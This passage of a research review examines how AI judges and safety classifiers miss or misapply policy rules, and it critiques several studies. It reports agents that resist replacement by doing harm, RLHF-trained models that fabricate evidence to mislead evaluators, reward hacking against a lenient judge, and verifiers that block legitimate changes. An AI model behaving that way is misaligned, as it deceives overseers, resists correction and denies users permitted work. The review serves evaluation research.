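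Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, rebuilt the method with open models. They used GPT-4o to sort requests into 12 categories of harm, generated reasoning with the rules for each category, and kept 500 examples. They also tested models without this training by putting the rules for all categories in the prompt, since a request's category isn't known in advance when a model is in use. For comparison, they tried a few simple rules with example cases. The table gives harm scores, where lower is better, under PAIR, an automated attack that rewords harmful requests until a model complies.

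| Model | No rules | All rules | Simple rules and cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 38.4 | 63.8 | 58.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 31.6 | 50.1 | 48.0 |
| Deepthought-8B | 69.3 | 41.2 | 38.5 |

The full rules made both Llama models easier to attack and Deepthought, a reasoning model, harder to attack. Jin and colleagues suggest that a long list makes a model concentrate on the listed harms and neglect others. That can't be the whole explanation, because the simple rules made the Llama models nearly as easy to attack as the full rules did. Asking these models to reason about safety at all may have been the larger problem. The experiment tested models answering requests, not judges, and did not vary the length of the rules separately from their content.

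Training on the 500 examples worked better for Llama-3-8B, lowering its score under the same attack to 33.9. Training on examples written with simple rules and cases lowered it to 27.5.

*RePolicy* (2026) trains a safeguard model to select the policy it applies. Each safety policy for AI agents has a title, a description of its scope and detailed requirements. The model uses the title and scope to choose a policy, then judges the agent's record by that policy's requirements. The training set has more than 20,000 records, each paired with the policy that applies, an explanation and a verdict, so developers can measure selection errors separately from errors of judgment. But because each record is paired with only one policy, an agent that both books a flight and edits a customer's details may be harder to cover.

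*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), by researchers working with Anthropic, tests teaching a model its specification before any examples of good behaviour. The researchers trained models on synthetic documents that discuss the specification, then fine-tuned them on conversations that follow it. In a small demonstration, one copy of an 8B model learned a specification that explained certain cheese preferences by affordability, and another copy learned one that explained them by loyalty to America. The researchers then trained both copies on the same statements of those preferences. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper items in areas such as art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

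Li and colleagues also tested models as company email agents. In the test, the agents discover they may be replaced and have a chance to prevent it by doing harm. The table shows how often the models misbehaved.

| Model | Before | Fine-tuning with written reasoning | Documents, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The middle column is based on the first training stage of deliberative alignment and leaves out the reinforcement learning. With enough fine-tuning data, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents as with them.

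These results suggest that a clause can affect a model even when later training data barely covers it. If a judge misses the clause, its rewards train the model to break it only when doing so raises the score. The experiments didn't use rewards from a judge, so they don't show whether the clause's earlier effect would survive that training. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published clause recall for the judges it uses in training.

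### The QuALITY case

One well-known experiment on flawed rewards turned out to involve a reward model that didn't see all of the text. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024, published at ICLR 2025), Wen, Zhong and colleagues reported that ordinary training made models better at convincing people but not more accurate. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward imitates human ratings.

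The researchers trained Llama-2-7B on QuALITY, a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens. The model had to choose between two answers to a question and argue for its choice. In separate runs, they used a task-specific reward model trained on people's ratings of such arguments and a general one trained on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots. Afterwards, 35 people judged the answers, with access to the passage and three minutes for each answer.

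Training with the general reward model raised people's approval of the model's answers by 9.4 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2% with this reward model and from 41.0% to 65.1% with the task-specific one. The trained models invented evidence more convincingly. In one case, a model supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up economic statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree.

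Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll reran this work's code as a first step toward extending it. They report the results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts 2026). Their rerun used the general reward model and reproduced the pattern in training, with reward rising while accuracy fell slightly. But the trained models gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time.

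The cause was in the code, which cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average passage, although Llama 2 can take in 4,096. The replicators used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened stories, and it classified 86% to 88% of the shortened stories as lacking the information needed to answer the question. GPT-4o may have misclassified some, but it answered at least 92% of the questions correctly from the full stories, so the estimate is probably close.

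The reward model received none of the story. It scored only the question, the two options and the model's argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the story. In the terms used above, its recall for answers that contradict the story was close to zero, and its scores depended on other features.

Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both models, switching to Llama-3.1-8B for its larger context window. They also had it reason before answering instead of afterwards, and rewrote the reward model's prompt. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original training it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

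To find out how much of this came from the missing text, they restored the cuts and kept the other changes.

| Setup | Text the models received | Accuracy after training | Reward rose while accuracy fell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code, Llama 2 | 482 tokens of story; none for the reward model | About 50% | Yes |
| New setup, Llama 3.1 | Full story for both | 72% | No |
| New setup with the cuts restored | Shortened story; none for the reward model | Little better than guessing | No |

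The missing text accounts for most of the lost learning, since accuracy fell back to near chance when the text was cut again. It doesn't by itself explain the reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. The reward hacking did not return when the text was cut again, so the older model or the original prompts must have contributed. Chandna and colleagues write in their summary that the missing text was entirely responsible, but their test contradicts this.

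The test also defines reward hacking narrowly, counting only cases where accuracy falls as the reward rises. A model whose accuracy stays at chance while its arguments become more persuasive would not count, though it could still mislead people. The replicators did not repeat the study with human evaluators, so it is unknown whether their models' wrong answers were any less convincing.

The experiment also can't show whether its results come from text missing in the judge's input or in the trained model's. A model that can't read the relevant part of the story has little chance of learning the right answer, however good its judge is. Giving the full story to the model but not the judge would directly test the problem in this section, but the replicators always gave it to both or neither.

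Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information on purpose, to imitate supervision by people who don't have time to check a long article, and that human judges in earlier research had not had the whole story either. They also said that truncation is common in popular training libraries and that many companies can't afford to train on long text. The replicators objected that judges in the earlier research had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations, and that the paper never mentions the restrictions. An appendix table does omit the passage from the reward models' inputs, but it also omits it from the inputs of the model being trained, which received part of it, so a reader could easily take the omission for shorthand.

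The reply explains why someone might study a poorly informed judge. It applies less well to the paper's human study, because those evaluators had three minutes with the passage, while the reward model was not given it.

In the same paper's programming experiment, each problem had about 34 tests on average, but a program earned the full reward if it passed the two simplest, because human evaluators tended to write only a few simple tests. The remaining tests had no effect on the reward, just as a clause has no effect when the judge never catches violations of it. After training, the evaluators' approval rate rose by 14.3 percentage points while correctness barely rose, and they accepted 47.9% of wrong programs, up from 29.6%. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program.

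When Wen and colleagues rewarded only programs that passed all the tests, correctness did improve. This comparison is closer to a controlled test of missing rules than the reading experiment, because it changed only the reward and kept the same problems and training method. Truncation also affected this comparison, though less severely. The code cut about a third of the problem descriptions at 384 tokens, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the training without that limit.

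## Policy classifiers that read many rules at once

A policy classifier can learn its rules in training or receive them with each request. Developers train traditional classifiers on thousands of examples that people have labelled under a policy, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). These classifiers learn to imitate the labels without ever receiving the policy itself, so a developer who changes a rule has to retrain them.

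OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, is a pair of open models with 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. Each takes a policy and some content, reasons in writing and returns a label. A gaming forum could write its own policy on posts about cheating and revise it by editing the prompt. Developers can also start from ready-made policies, such as those in OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026).

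A classifier that reads the policy every time is more flexible than a traditional one, but it can lose part of the policy to truncation or fail to use part of it. Traditional classifiers avoid these failures because they don't read policy text.

This method is also slower. OpenAI developed it for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which it trained with rewards for matching human experts' labels. In some launches, this kind of reasoning has used up to 16% of total computing power. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI therefore runs small, fast classifiers first and sends Safety Reasoner only the content they flag, so anything they miss never reaches it. OpenAI also says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard.

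### What exact match measures

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives results for a test in which the models received several policies at once. OpenAI scored the models by exact match, which counts a case as correct only if every policy label is correct.

| Exact match | 120 billion parameters | 20 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 46.3% | 43.6% |
| gpt-oss, the models OpenAI built it from | 32.5% | 32.1% |

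Safety Reasoner did best, with 52.2%, and the general-purpose model gpt-5-thinking scored 43.2%. These scores look poor, but exact match falls quickly as the number of labels grows. If a classifier judges each rule correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets all n rules right is:

exact match = pⁿ

A classifier that is 99% accurate on each rule gets every label right in 90% of cases with 10 rules, but in only 37% of cases with 100. A low exact-match score therefore does not prove that the classifier neglected part of the policy.

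OpenAI doesn't report how many policies each case had, how long they were, or how the models did on the same cases with one policy at a time. If each case had five policies, a score of 46.3% would correspond to about 86% accuracy per policy. If each had ten, 46.3% would correspond to 92.6% per policy and Safety Reasoner's 52.2% to 93.7%, so a six-point gap in exact match could come from a one-point difference per policy.

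Real errors are rarely independent. Suppose a classifier applies 100 rules to each of 1,000 cases and gets 1% of the labels wrong, or 1,000 labels. Exact match is 90% if those errors are concentrated in 100 cases with ten each, but zero if every case has one. You therefore can't calculate accuracy per rule from an exact-match score without knowing how the errors cluster.

Errors also add up when the classifier returns only a single verdict, compliant or not. Suppose it wrongly judges each rule to be broken 1% of the time, independently of the others. With 100 rules, it would pass only 37% of compliant material. Adding rules can therefore raise the false-alarm rate even if the extra text doesn't change how the classifier applies each rule.

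A fairer way to test whether many rules in one prompt cause errors is to ask about the same rules separately. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark, supports both methods. The classifier either reads the full policy and lists every violated rule, or judges one rule at a time, with its answers then combined into a list. Errors accumulate under both methods, so a gap between the two scores has to come from something else, such as the classifier neglecting part of the text. The gap would still not show the effect of length alone, because the single-rule method also organises the relevant parts of the policy for the classifier.

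### Policies with up to 100 rules

*DynaGuard* (2025) introduced a classifier for user-written policies and a benchmark called DynaBench. The general-purpose model Qwen3 became less accurate on that benchmark as policies grew from a single rule to more than 40. The comparison groups existing cases by number of rules, so the longer policies also came with different rules and conversations.

*AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports better results on long policies. The researchers built AdaptiveSafety, a dataset of 10,939 training and 1,000 test examples, most of them records of agents at work. Each example has a policy of 1 to 100 rules, and the classifier has to list every rule the agent broke. In some examples, the researchers changed only a permission or an exception in the policy, and in others they changed only what the agent did. They also reordered and renumbered rules, and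 added relevant rules the agent had not broken.

The training reward penalised incomplete lists of broken rules. If an agent broke two rules, a response earned 1 for naming both in the right order, about 0.33 for naming only one, and −0.5 for naming neither. A reward based only on the overall verdict would have given the same score for naming one rule as for naming both.

The largest of the resulting models, AdaGuard-8B, reached 88.4% accuracy on the overall verdict and 77.2% exact match for policies of 51 to 100 rules, compared with averages of 89.5% and 77.1% across all lengths. If its errors were independent, an exact match of 77.2% would require an accuracy per rule of 99.5% with 51 rules and 99.7% with 100. Most rules in a long policy are irrelevant to any one record, and a classifier can easily mark them as unbroken, which makes such high accuracy per rule easier to reach.

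The groups of different lengths contain different examples, as Feng and colleagues warn, so the result doesn't measure how adding rules affects a given case. It does show that a fairly small model, with suitable training, can handle dozens of rules in one prompt without the collapse in accuracy that exact-match scores might suggest.

Exact match can be misleading on the same test because half the examples are compliant, so a classifier that always answered "no violation" would score 50%. GPT-5.2 scored 52.7%. The published accuracy, recall and exact-match figures are enough to calculate each model's separate scores on compliant and violating examples.

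| Measure | AdaGuard-8B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match, all examples | 77.1% | 52.7% |
| Compliant examples passed | 96.8% | 58.4% |
| Violating examples flagged | 82.2% | 93.8% |
| Violating examples with the exact list of broken rules | 57.4% | 47.0% |
| Share of all broken rules reported | 65.6% | 78.2% |

GPT-5.2 reported more of the broken rules than AdaGuard. Its exact-match score was low mainly because it wrongly flagged 42% of the compliant examples. A model that overlooked prohibitions would miss violations instead, although overlooking exceptions could explain some of the false alarms. AdaGuard had a higher exact-match score but missed about a third of the broken rules, which would matter more in a safety check.

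AdaGuard also had the advantage of training on data similar to AdaptiveSafety, where DynaGuard-8B scored only 64.1%. On DynaBench, DynaGuard-8B was more accurate, with 80.1% to AdaGuard's 76.8%. Each model did better on the data that resembled its own training set. GPT-5.2's exact match rose to 82.9% on DynaBench, so the choice of test can change a score by 30 points.

The software for Laya, a decision model in the comparison, truncates input at 512 tokens in one version and 1,024 in another. Both versions cut text from at least one question in every AdaptiveSafety example. Laya still returned a valid answer every time, but its accuracy was close to guessing, at 54.4% for one version and 52.3% for the other. Feng and colleagues detected the cuts and caution that these scores don't measure what Laya could do with the full text. They could not tell whether the servers running GPT-5.2 and another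 decision model, Jev, had also truncated their inputs.

### Verdicts that don't depend on the rule

A classifier can return the right label without using the rule that justifies it. A model trained on safety data may flag a threatening message whether or not the policy forbids threats. Such a model would score well on ordinary policies but fail on unusual ones.

Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) tested for this in *LPG* by deleting only the rules that a piece of content violated. The content complied with everything left in the policy, so the right verdict changed from unsafe to safe. They separately reordered the rules, which should have made no difference. The table shows how often each model gave the right verdict after the deletion, and its accuracy before and after the reordering.

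| Model | "Safe" after the deletion | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, changed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 75.60% | 72.83% |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 82% | 77.25% | 77.68% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 36% | 81.65% | 74.23% |

DynaGuard-8B, the only model in the table trained specifically as a policy classifier, did worst on the deletion test. It was the most accurate of the three with the rules in their original order, but lost 7.4 points when the order changed. Li and colleagues conclude that its specialised training weakened its ability to follow the policy it was given.

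The models did make some use of the policy. When the researchers removed every rule, accuracy fell by 12 to 20 points and the models passed almost everything. DynaGuard-8B seems to need some policy in the prompt before it flags content, but it often flags content whether or not the relevant rule is there. Some of these verdicts may be defensible, since a remaining rule could overlap with the deleted one. Qwen3-4B's 64% is less impressive than it looks, because the model flagged few violations even with the full policy (its F1 score was 26.9%), and a model that rarely flags anything will tend to answer "safe" after a deletion too.

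Li and colleagues write that models reasoning freely tend to "skim policy text" and fall back on safety habits learned in training. The deletion test supports the claim about habits, but it can't show that models skim, because a model could read the remaining rules and still flag the content. The skimming claim also fits poorly with their table, where Qwen3-4B did better on both tests when it reasoned first.

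Llama Guard, a specialised safety classifier, had a similar problem. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) compared it with the general-purpose model its developers built it from. On randomly chosen posts from the social network Bluesky, Llama Guard had an F1 score of 0.14, while the general model had 0.44. Giving Llama Guard Bluesky's full policy did not close the gap.

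If a classifier always trains on the same policy, it can learn the labels without learning to read the rules. Training on AdaptiveSafety counters this by pairing the same record with different policies. *SingGuard* (2026) applies the same idea to a classifier of text and images. It trains the classifier on the same content under the full set of rules, a subset, a single rule that may be irrelevant, or a reworded version, and recomputes the correct label each time. A classifier that follows a fixed habit, such as always labeling threats as violations, then gives wrong answers in training.

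Li and colleagues also varied the policy while training their own classifier, LPG-4B, and required it to name the rules behind each verdict. It reached 96.85% accuracy on GuardSet-X, the dataset used for the reordering test, although its training data included other examples from the same source. On a version of DynaBench with rules reordered and deleted to expose the problem, it scored 72.19%, barely ahead of DynaGuard-8B's 71.82%, so varying the policy and naming the rules did little to improve accuracy there.

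### Short and complete policies

A developer can avoid some of these problems by keeping the policy short. *GPT‑OSS‑Safeguard*, an independent online tutorial on the model of the same name, cites early testing and recommends policies of 400 to 600 tokens. According to the tutorial, the model can still give reasonable output with policies of about 10,000 tokens. The tutorial gives no details of the testing, and OpenAI's technical report doesn't recommend a length, so these figures are at most a starting point for a developer's own tests.

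Real policies are much longer than 600 tokens, which is roughly 450 words. Majumdar and colleagues counted 3,014 words in Bluesky's policy, 9,412 in X's, 10,643 in TikTok's and 26,298 in Meta's, which is nearly as long as Claude's constitution. A developer who wants a short prompt has to leave out most of such a policy, and the details are the obvious part to cut.

Majumdar and colleagues tested how models judge posts when details of the policy are missing. They divided Bluesky's policy into short definitions of each label (242 words), the principles behind them (1,574 words), and detailed rules on what each label covers and exempts (1,198 words). Bluesky doesn't publish its moderators' instructions, so the detailed rules came from Hive, a service that automatically labels some of Bluesky's content. Several models then judged 1,000 random posts using different combinations of the three parts.

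Given only the definitions, the models flagged far more posts than people did. Adding detailed rules roughly halved the number they flagged and raised F1 scores by up to 25%. The rules define what falls outside a label as well as inside it, so one would expect this effect from restoring missing exceptions. Adding the principles as well slightly increased flagging, but it stayed below the level with definitions alone.

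The improvement was measured on few violations, because people judged only 2.7% of the random posts unsafe. With the full policy, the best model, Gemini 3.5, caught 18 of the 27 unsafe posts, a recall of 0.67. The experiment is still useful evidence against shortening a policy by default. The models did better with the full text than with the definitions, although the full text is about 4,000 tokens, several times the tutorial's recommended maximum. However, the tutorial discusses different models, and even Bluesky's full policy is short compared with Meta's.

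The researchers also asked models to quote the parts of the policy that supported their verdicts on 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already labelled. Of the policy's 177 rules, Gemma 4 never cited 50.3% and Qwen 3.5 never cited 47.5%. Many of those rules probably had no bearing on the posts, so these figures don't measure how many relevant rules the models missed.

The citations are more informative where the models disagreed. On posts that Gemma 4 labelled "rude" and Qwen 3.5 labelled safe, Gemma more often cited the definition of rudeness and Qwen more often cited the exceptions. Both models had the same full policy, so the disagreement seems to come from which clause they gave more weight. Without the exceptions, the policy would not have supported Qwen's verdicts.

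A developer can select the rules that seem relevant to each case instead of shortening the policy for every case. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) tested a version of this on 2,829 pairs of Reddit comments. Each pair had one comment that broke a rule of its community and one that complied. The model had to name the broken rule or answer "no rules broken".

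For each comment, the researchers retrieved the five most similar comments from the same community's past decisions instead of searching the rules directly. In one setting, they kept only the rules that the retrieved comments had broken. The table shows the results for Jev, with the score for always answering "no rules broken" in the last row.

| What Jev received | Overall score | Correct rule named for violations | Compliant comments passed |
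|---|---|---|---|
| All rules | 48.4% | 35.3% | 61.4% |
| All rules and five past decisions | 53.6% | 43.9% | 63.2% |
| Five past decisions and only the rules broken in them | 58.2% | 28.7% | 87.6% |
| Always "no rules broken" | 50.0% | 0% | 100% |

Cutting the list raised the overall score from 53.6% to 58.2%, but the share of violations for which Jev named the right rule fell from 43.9% to 28.7%. The gain came entirely from compliant comments. With fewer rules to choose from, Jev had fewer ways to raise a false alarm, and when none of the five past comments had broken a rule, "no rules broken" was the only possible answer. A developer who compared overall scores would choose the setting that misses more violations.

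Most of those misses occurred because the shortened list left out the rule that the comment had broken. The paper reports how often the list included the broken rule for each type of rule, and the average over all 2,829 violations is about 42%. Even a perfect classifier could not have named the right rule more often than that. Jev named it for 28.7% of violations, or about two-thirds of those where the list included it. Less common types of rule were left out most often. The list included the right rule for only 12% of violations of rules against reposts and 8% of violations of rules about location.

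Adding past decisions while keeping every rule made the prompt longer, but it improved both the overall score and the share of violations matched to the correct rule. The effect was larger on 3,302 sentences judged under Facebook's 41 hate-speech policies, where Jev matched 54.3% of violations to the right policy, up from 27.6%. With the policies alone, it had flagged 98.2% of violations but usually named the wrong policy. The past decisions probably helped it tell similar policies apart, which is more a problem of judgment than of missing text.

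The shortened list also worked better where there were more past decisions to draw on. In six large Reddit communities, cutting the list raised the overall score from 65.1% to 71.1% and the share of violations matched to the correct rule from 62.3% to 66.0%. Rules that moderators enforce often are likely to appear among the retrieved decisions, but this kind of selection would leave out a new rule until someone had enforced it, however clearly the policy states it.

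Selecting from the written policies avoids that problem. *Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) arranges policies on subjects such as moderation, privacy and cybersecurity in a tree. Its classifier works down the tree to choose a policy, then judges the content under it. On 7,033 test cases, it chose the right policy 93.1% of the time and reached 93.7% accuracy on safety verdicts. The classifier would therefore be using the wrong policy in roughly one case in 14, though that doesn't always lead to a wrong verdict.

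## Checking an agent's record against a policy

An agent's record is harder to check than a single post, because whether an action was allowed often depends on something much earlier in the record. A refund at the end of a conversation may be allowed only if the customer proved their identity at the start. To check the refund, the judge needs both passages and the rule that connects them.

Sungbin Im tested several ways of checking an agent's record against a policy in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, a November 2026 study of tau2-bench. Two agents, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, handled 90 airline and retail tasks, with another model playing the customer. Each business had a written policy. Im ran every task three times with each agent at each of four levels of safeguards, for a total of 2,160 conversations.

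Four evaluators then scored each conversation. The first was the benchmark's own scoring, which compares the final state of the database with the correct one. The second was a judge, GPT-4.1-mini, which read the transcript without the policy and returned pass or fail. The third was the same model with the policy in its prompt. The fourth, called the boundary evaluator, was a short program that compared whether the task called for a change to the database with whether the agent made one.

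The judge was consistent but lenient. When it judged the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. It agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2% of conversations, and in 929 of the 946 disagreements, it passed a conversation that the benchmark failed.

To find out which evaluator was right, Im and a colleague labelled 120 of the conversations by hand. They judged whether the agent had handled the request correctly, complied with the policy, and been right to change the database or leave it alone. In 11 conversations, the agent had made a change that the policy forbade, such as cancelling a reservation that the airline did not allow customers to cancel.

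### An order status at character 950

Im's safeguards were meant to stop forbidden changes before they reached the database. A verifier, again GPT-4.1-mini, checked each change the agent proposed against the policy. At the lowest level, the software recorded any objection but let the change go ahead. At the next level, the agent could revise the change up to twice, and the last version went ahead even if the verifier still objected. At the strictest level, the software blocked the change and ended the conversation.

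The verifier read a digest of the conversation instead of the full text. The digest contained the first 800 characters of each of the 20 most recent messages. If the digest exceeded 6,000 characters, the software kept only the last 8 messages. Eight messages of 800 characters come to 6,400, so a few long database results could easily trigger the cut to 8 messages.

In the example described earlier, the 800-character limit caused a legitimate change to a retail order to be refused. The database had returned 1,304 characters about the order, with its status at character 950, past the limit. The verifier rejected the change five times, and each rejection after the first stated that the conversation did not confirm that the order was pending. The software then blocked the change. The benchmark's scoring failed the conversation, but the judge, which read a polite exchange, passed it.

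The other limit caused a similar error when a customer asked to cancel one order and return another. The customer had proved their identity early in the conversation, but five long database results pushed the digest past 6,000 characters, so the software dropped the older messages, including the identity check. The verifier rejected the requests three times, twice because it had no evidence of the customer's identity, and the agent gave up. The software recorded the conversation as completed, with no sign that a safeguard had stopped anything.

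In the retail tasks, 59.4% of database results exceeded 800 characters, compared with 27.5% in the airline tasks. These figures do not measure how often the verifier lost something it needed, because the missing text may have been irrelevant.

The overall results fit this explanation but do not prove it. By the boundary evaluator's measure, with GPT-4.1 handling retail tasks, 17 of 120 conversations succeeded without safeguards but failed with the strictest ones, and 4 did the reverse. The difference was not statistically significant after correction for the study's eight comparisons. Im traced the defect in individual conversations but did not measure how much of the overall result it explains, and did not repeat the runs with a corrected verifier.

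Im found the same kind of truncation in the software that prepared conversations for the human annotators. It was fixed before labelling began; otherwise, the annotators checking the judges would have been missing evidence too.

### The same judge with full transcripts

The judge that scored the finished conversations also received shortened text. The software kept only 600 characters of each database result, which would have removed the order status as well. If the transcript was still longer than 12,000 characters, the software replaced the middle with a marker. The prompt nevertheless described the text as the full transcript.

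Of the 120 labelled conversations, 57 were over the 12,000-character limit. Im ran the judge again on all 120 with nothing removed, and only 8 verdicts changed. The judge passed 10 of the 11 forbidden changes, compared with all 11 when it saw the shortened text. It failed 6 of the 53 conversations in which the agent had made the wrong decision about changing the database, down from 8.

Missing text therefore explains little of this judge's leniency, though it does explain the verifier's refusals. But the rerun is weak evidence about long inputs, because the longest full transcript had 26,195 characters, or roughly 6,500 tokens, which is short compared with many agent logs.

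Without the policy, the judge had no direct way of knowing which changes were forbidden. But when Im gave it both the full transcript and the policy, it passed all 11. The prompt now contained both the rule and the evidence, so the judge must have overlooked something or judged it badly, though the verdicts don't show which.

### A stronger judge with the policy

Im then tried GPT-4.1 and the reasoning model GPT-5.6 Sol as judges. The table shows their results when given full transcripts. "Wrong decisions" are the 53 conversations in which the agent should have acted differently on the database, including the 11 forbidden changes. "Correct conversations" are the 55 that people approved on all three questions.

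| Evaluator | Forbidden changes caught (of 11) | Wrong decisions caught (of 53) | Correct conversations failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with policy | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2 | 14 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 1 | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 | 34 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 11 | 51 | 40 |
| Boundary evaluator | 11 | 24 | 2 |
| Benchmark's scoring | 11 | 40 | 9 |

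With the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol caught every forbidden change. It failed 96% of the wrong decisions, but it also failed 40 of the 55 correct conversations (73%), a difference of 23 points. Without the policy, it failed 64% of the wrong decisions and 20% of the correct conversations, a difference of 44 points, so it was better at telling good conversations from bad ones. A developer who measured only clause recall would have chosen the version with the policy. In training, that version's many false alarms would cancel much of the penalty for real violations.

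This result does not show that length was the cause, because adding the policy also gave the judge new rules to apply. Im did not run a version with the same amount of irrelevant text, which would have helped separate the two effects. Some of Sol's false alarms could come from overlooking exceptions or from applying the rules too strictly, as with GPT-5.2's false alarms on AdaptiveSafety.

Part of the gap may also come from the human labels. At first, the two annotators agreed on policy compliance in 65% of conversations. They then decided to judge compliance by the final state, so an agent that made a mistake and corrected it counted as compliant. Their agreement rose to 74%. Sol may have marked some conversations non-compliant for procedural slips that the annotators had chosen not to count.

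Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, found that a judge behaved similarly on tau-bench, an earlier benchmark of customer-service tasks. One agent scored nine points higher than another on the benchmark's own measure, but the judge ranked it lower because of a procedural habit that doesn't affect the benchmark score. Whether this is an error depends on what the developer wants to enforce. A company that requires agents to ask for confirmation may well want to know whenever one fails to ask, even if the final booking is right.

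The boundary evaluator scored perfectly on forbidden changes because Im counted a change as forbidden only if the agent made it in a task that called for none, which is exactly what the program checks. It missed 29 of the 53 wrong decisions. In 25 of the 29, the task did call for a change, but the agent made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time. The program, like any similar check written from policy clauses, must also be told in advance whether each request should lead to a change.

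### False alarms with short prompts

A judge can be too strict even when it reads very little. In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained a model to play an airline customer and provoke a booking agent into breaking its rules. Programs checked 16 of the agent's 20 rules, and a language model helped judge the other four during training. For each verdict, this judge received one rule, the relevant part of the conversation and evidence from the agent's tools.

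Two of the researchers labelled 208 of these cases by hand and disagreed on one. In the other 207, they found violations in 42 cases (20%), while the judge flagged 159 (77%). The judge caught 38 of the 42 violating cases (90% recall), but it also flagged 121 of the 165 compliant ones (73%), the same false-positive rate as GPT-5.6 Sol with the full policy.

The errors varied widely by rule.

| Rule | Share of the judge's reports that people confirmed |
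|---|---|
| Mention upgrades when available | 65% |
| Do not reveal internal pricing | 18% |
| Suggest a return flight where plausible | 12% |
| Get confirmation before changing a booking | 0% |

Length does not explain these false alarms, because the judge had only one rule to apply and part of a conversation to read. Some of the segments may have left out relevant text, but that probably doesn't explain the false alarms on the confirmation rule. The agent almost never changed a booking, yet the judge reported unconfirmed changes when the agent had made none, which looks like poor judgment.

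Repeating the judge's calls did not reveal the problem, because repeated calls agreed on more than 90% of labels in a separate set of 50 conversations. Mishra and colleagues had also used the judge's verdicts in the reward for the simulated customer. In one training run, the judge's reports of unconfirmed changes rose from 133 to 302, but a programmed check supported none of these reports. The simulated customer had learned to produce conversations that the judge misread. When Mishra and colleagues scored all 20 rules with programs, the best versions had found violations of 11 rules instead of 12.

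The instructions can matter as much as the amount of text. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) used 400 records from a simulated support desk, some with a single planted fault. A judge with 14 billion parameters first read only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. For four kinds of fault that left the reply unchanged, it flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty records. It flagged the fault-free versions just as often because their requests and replies were identical, so the apparent recall was only a false-alarm rate.

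Mohammadi then showed the judge every step. When asked only about the reply, the judge flagged faulty records 69 percentage points more often than fault-free ones. When told to check each step, it flagged every faulty record and no fault-free ones, a difference of 100 points. The judge had access to the steps both times, so missing text cannot explain the improvement.

### Long logs and difficult cases

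Other studies do find that judges perform worse on longer records. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents for problems such as changing files they should have left alone. Programs measured seven kinds of misbehaviour, and language models judged the other four from the agents' logs. Three people labelled 200 runs for comparison. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the majority of the three, with Cohen's kappa in brackets. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

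| What the judge checked | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent read the right files? | 96.5% (0.85) | 85.0% (0.08) | 85.0% (−0.01) |
| Did it follow the instructions? | 72.0% (0.37) | 68.5% (−0.12) | 70.5% (−0.03) |
| Did it leave its environment intact? | 92.5% (−0.01) | 98.0% (−0.01) | 74.0% (−0.01) |
| Did it avoid wasting resources? | 93.5% (−0.02) | 98.0% (−0.01) | 48.0% (0.01) |

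Do and colleagues attribute the weak agreement on instructions to long logs, because the judge has to follow every action and work out their combined result. The kappa values, which correct for chance agreement, complicate this explanation because Gemini's was higher for instructions than for either the environment or resources. Its uncorrected agreement on whether the agent left its environment intact was 92.5%, but violations were so rare that chance alone would have produced about the same figure. The low percentage for instructions therefore doesn't show that this was the hardest check.

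Do and colleagues also read the judges' reasoning and found that most disagreements with people came from runs with exceptionally long logs. This is more direct evidence about length. They suggest that the judges lost track of what the agent had done over the whole run, but they didn't test this. Length itself may not be the cause, because an agent that is struggling tends to retry and backtrack, which makes its log both longer and harder to judge.

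The same difficulty affects an analysis of AgentRewardBench, a set of expert-labelled records from agents that browse the web. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) cites the analysis, in which three judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successful runs in the shortest third of the records but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. These errors are false alarms, since the judges failed runs that had succeeded. The longest third also includes runs that hit a length limit, and according to the paper, the figures do not show that length alone caused the drop.

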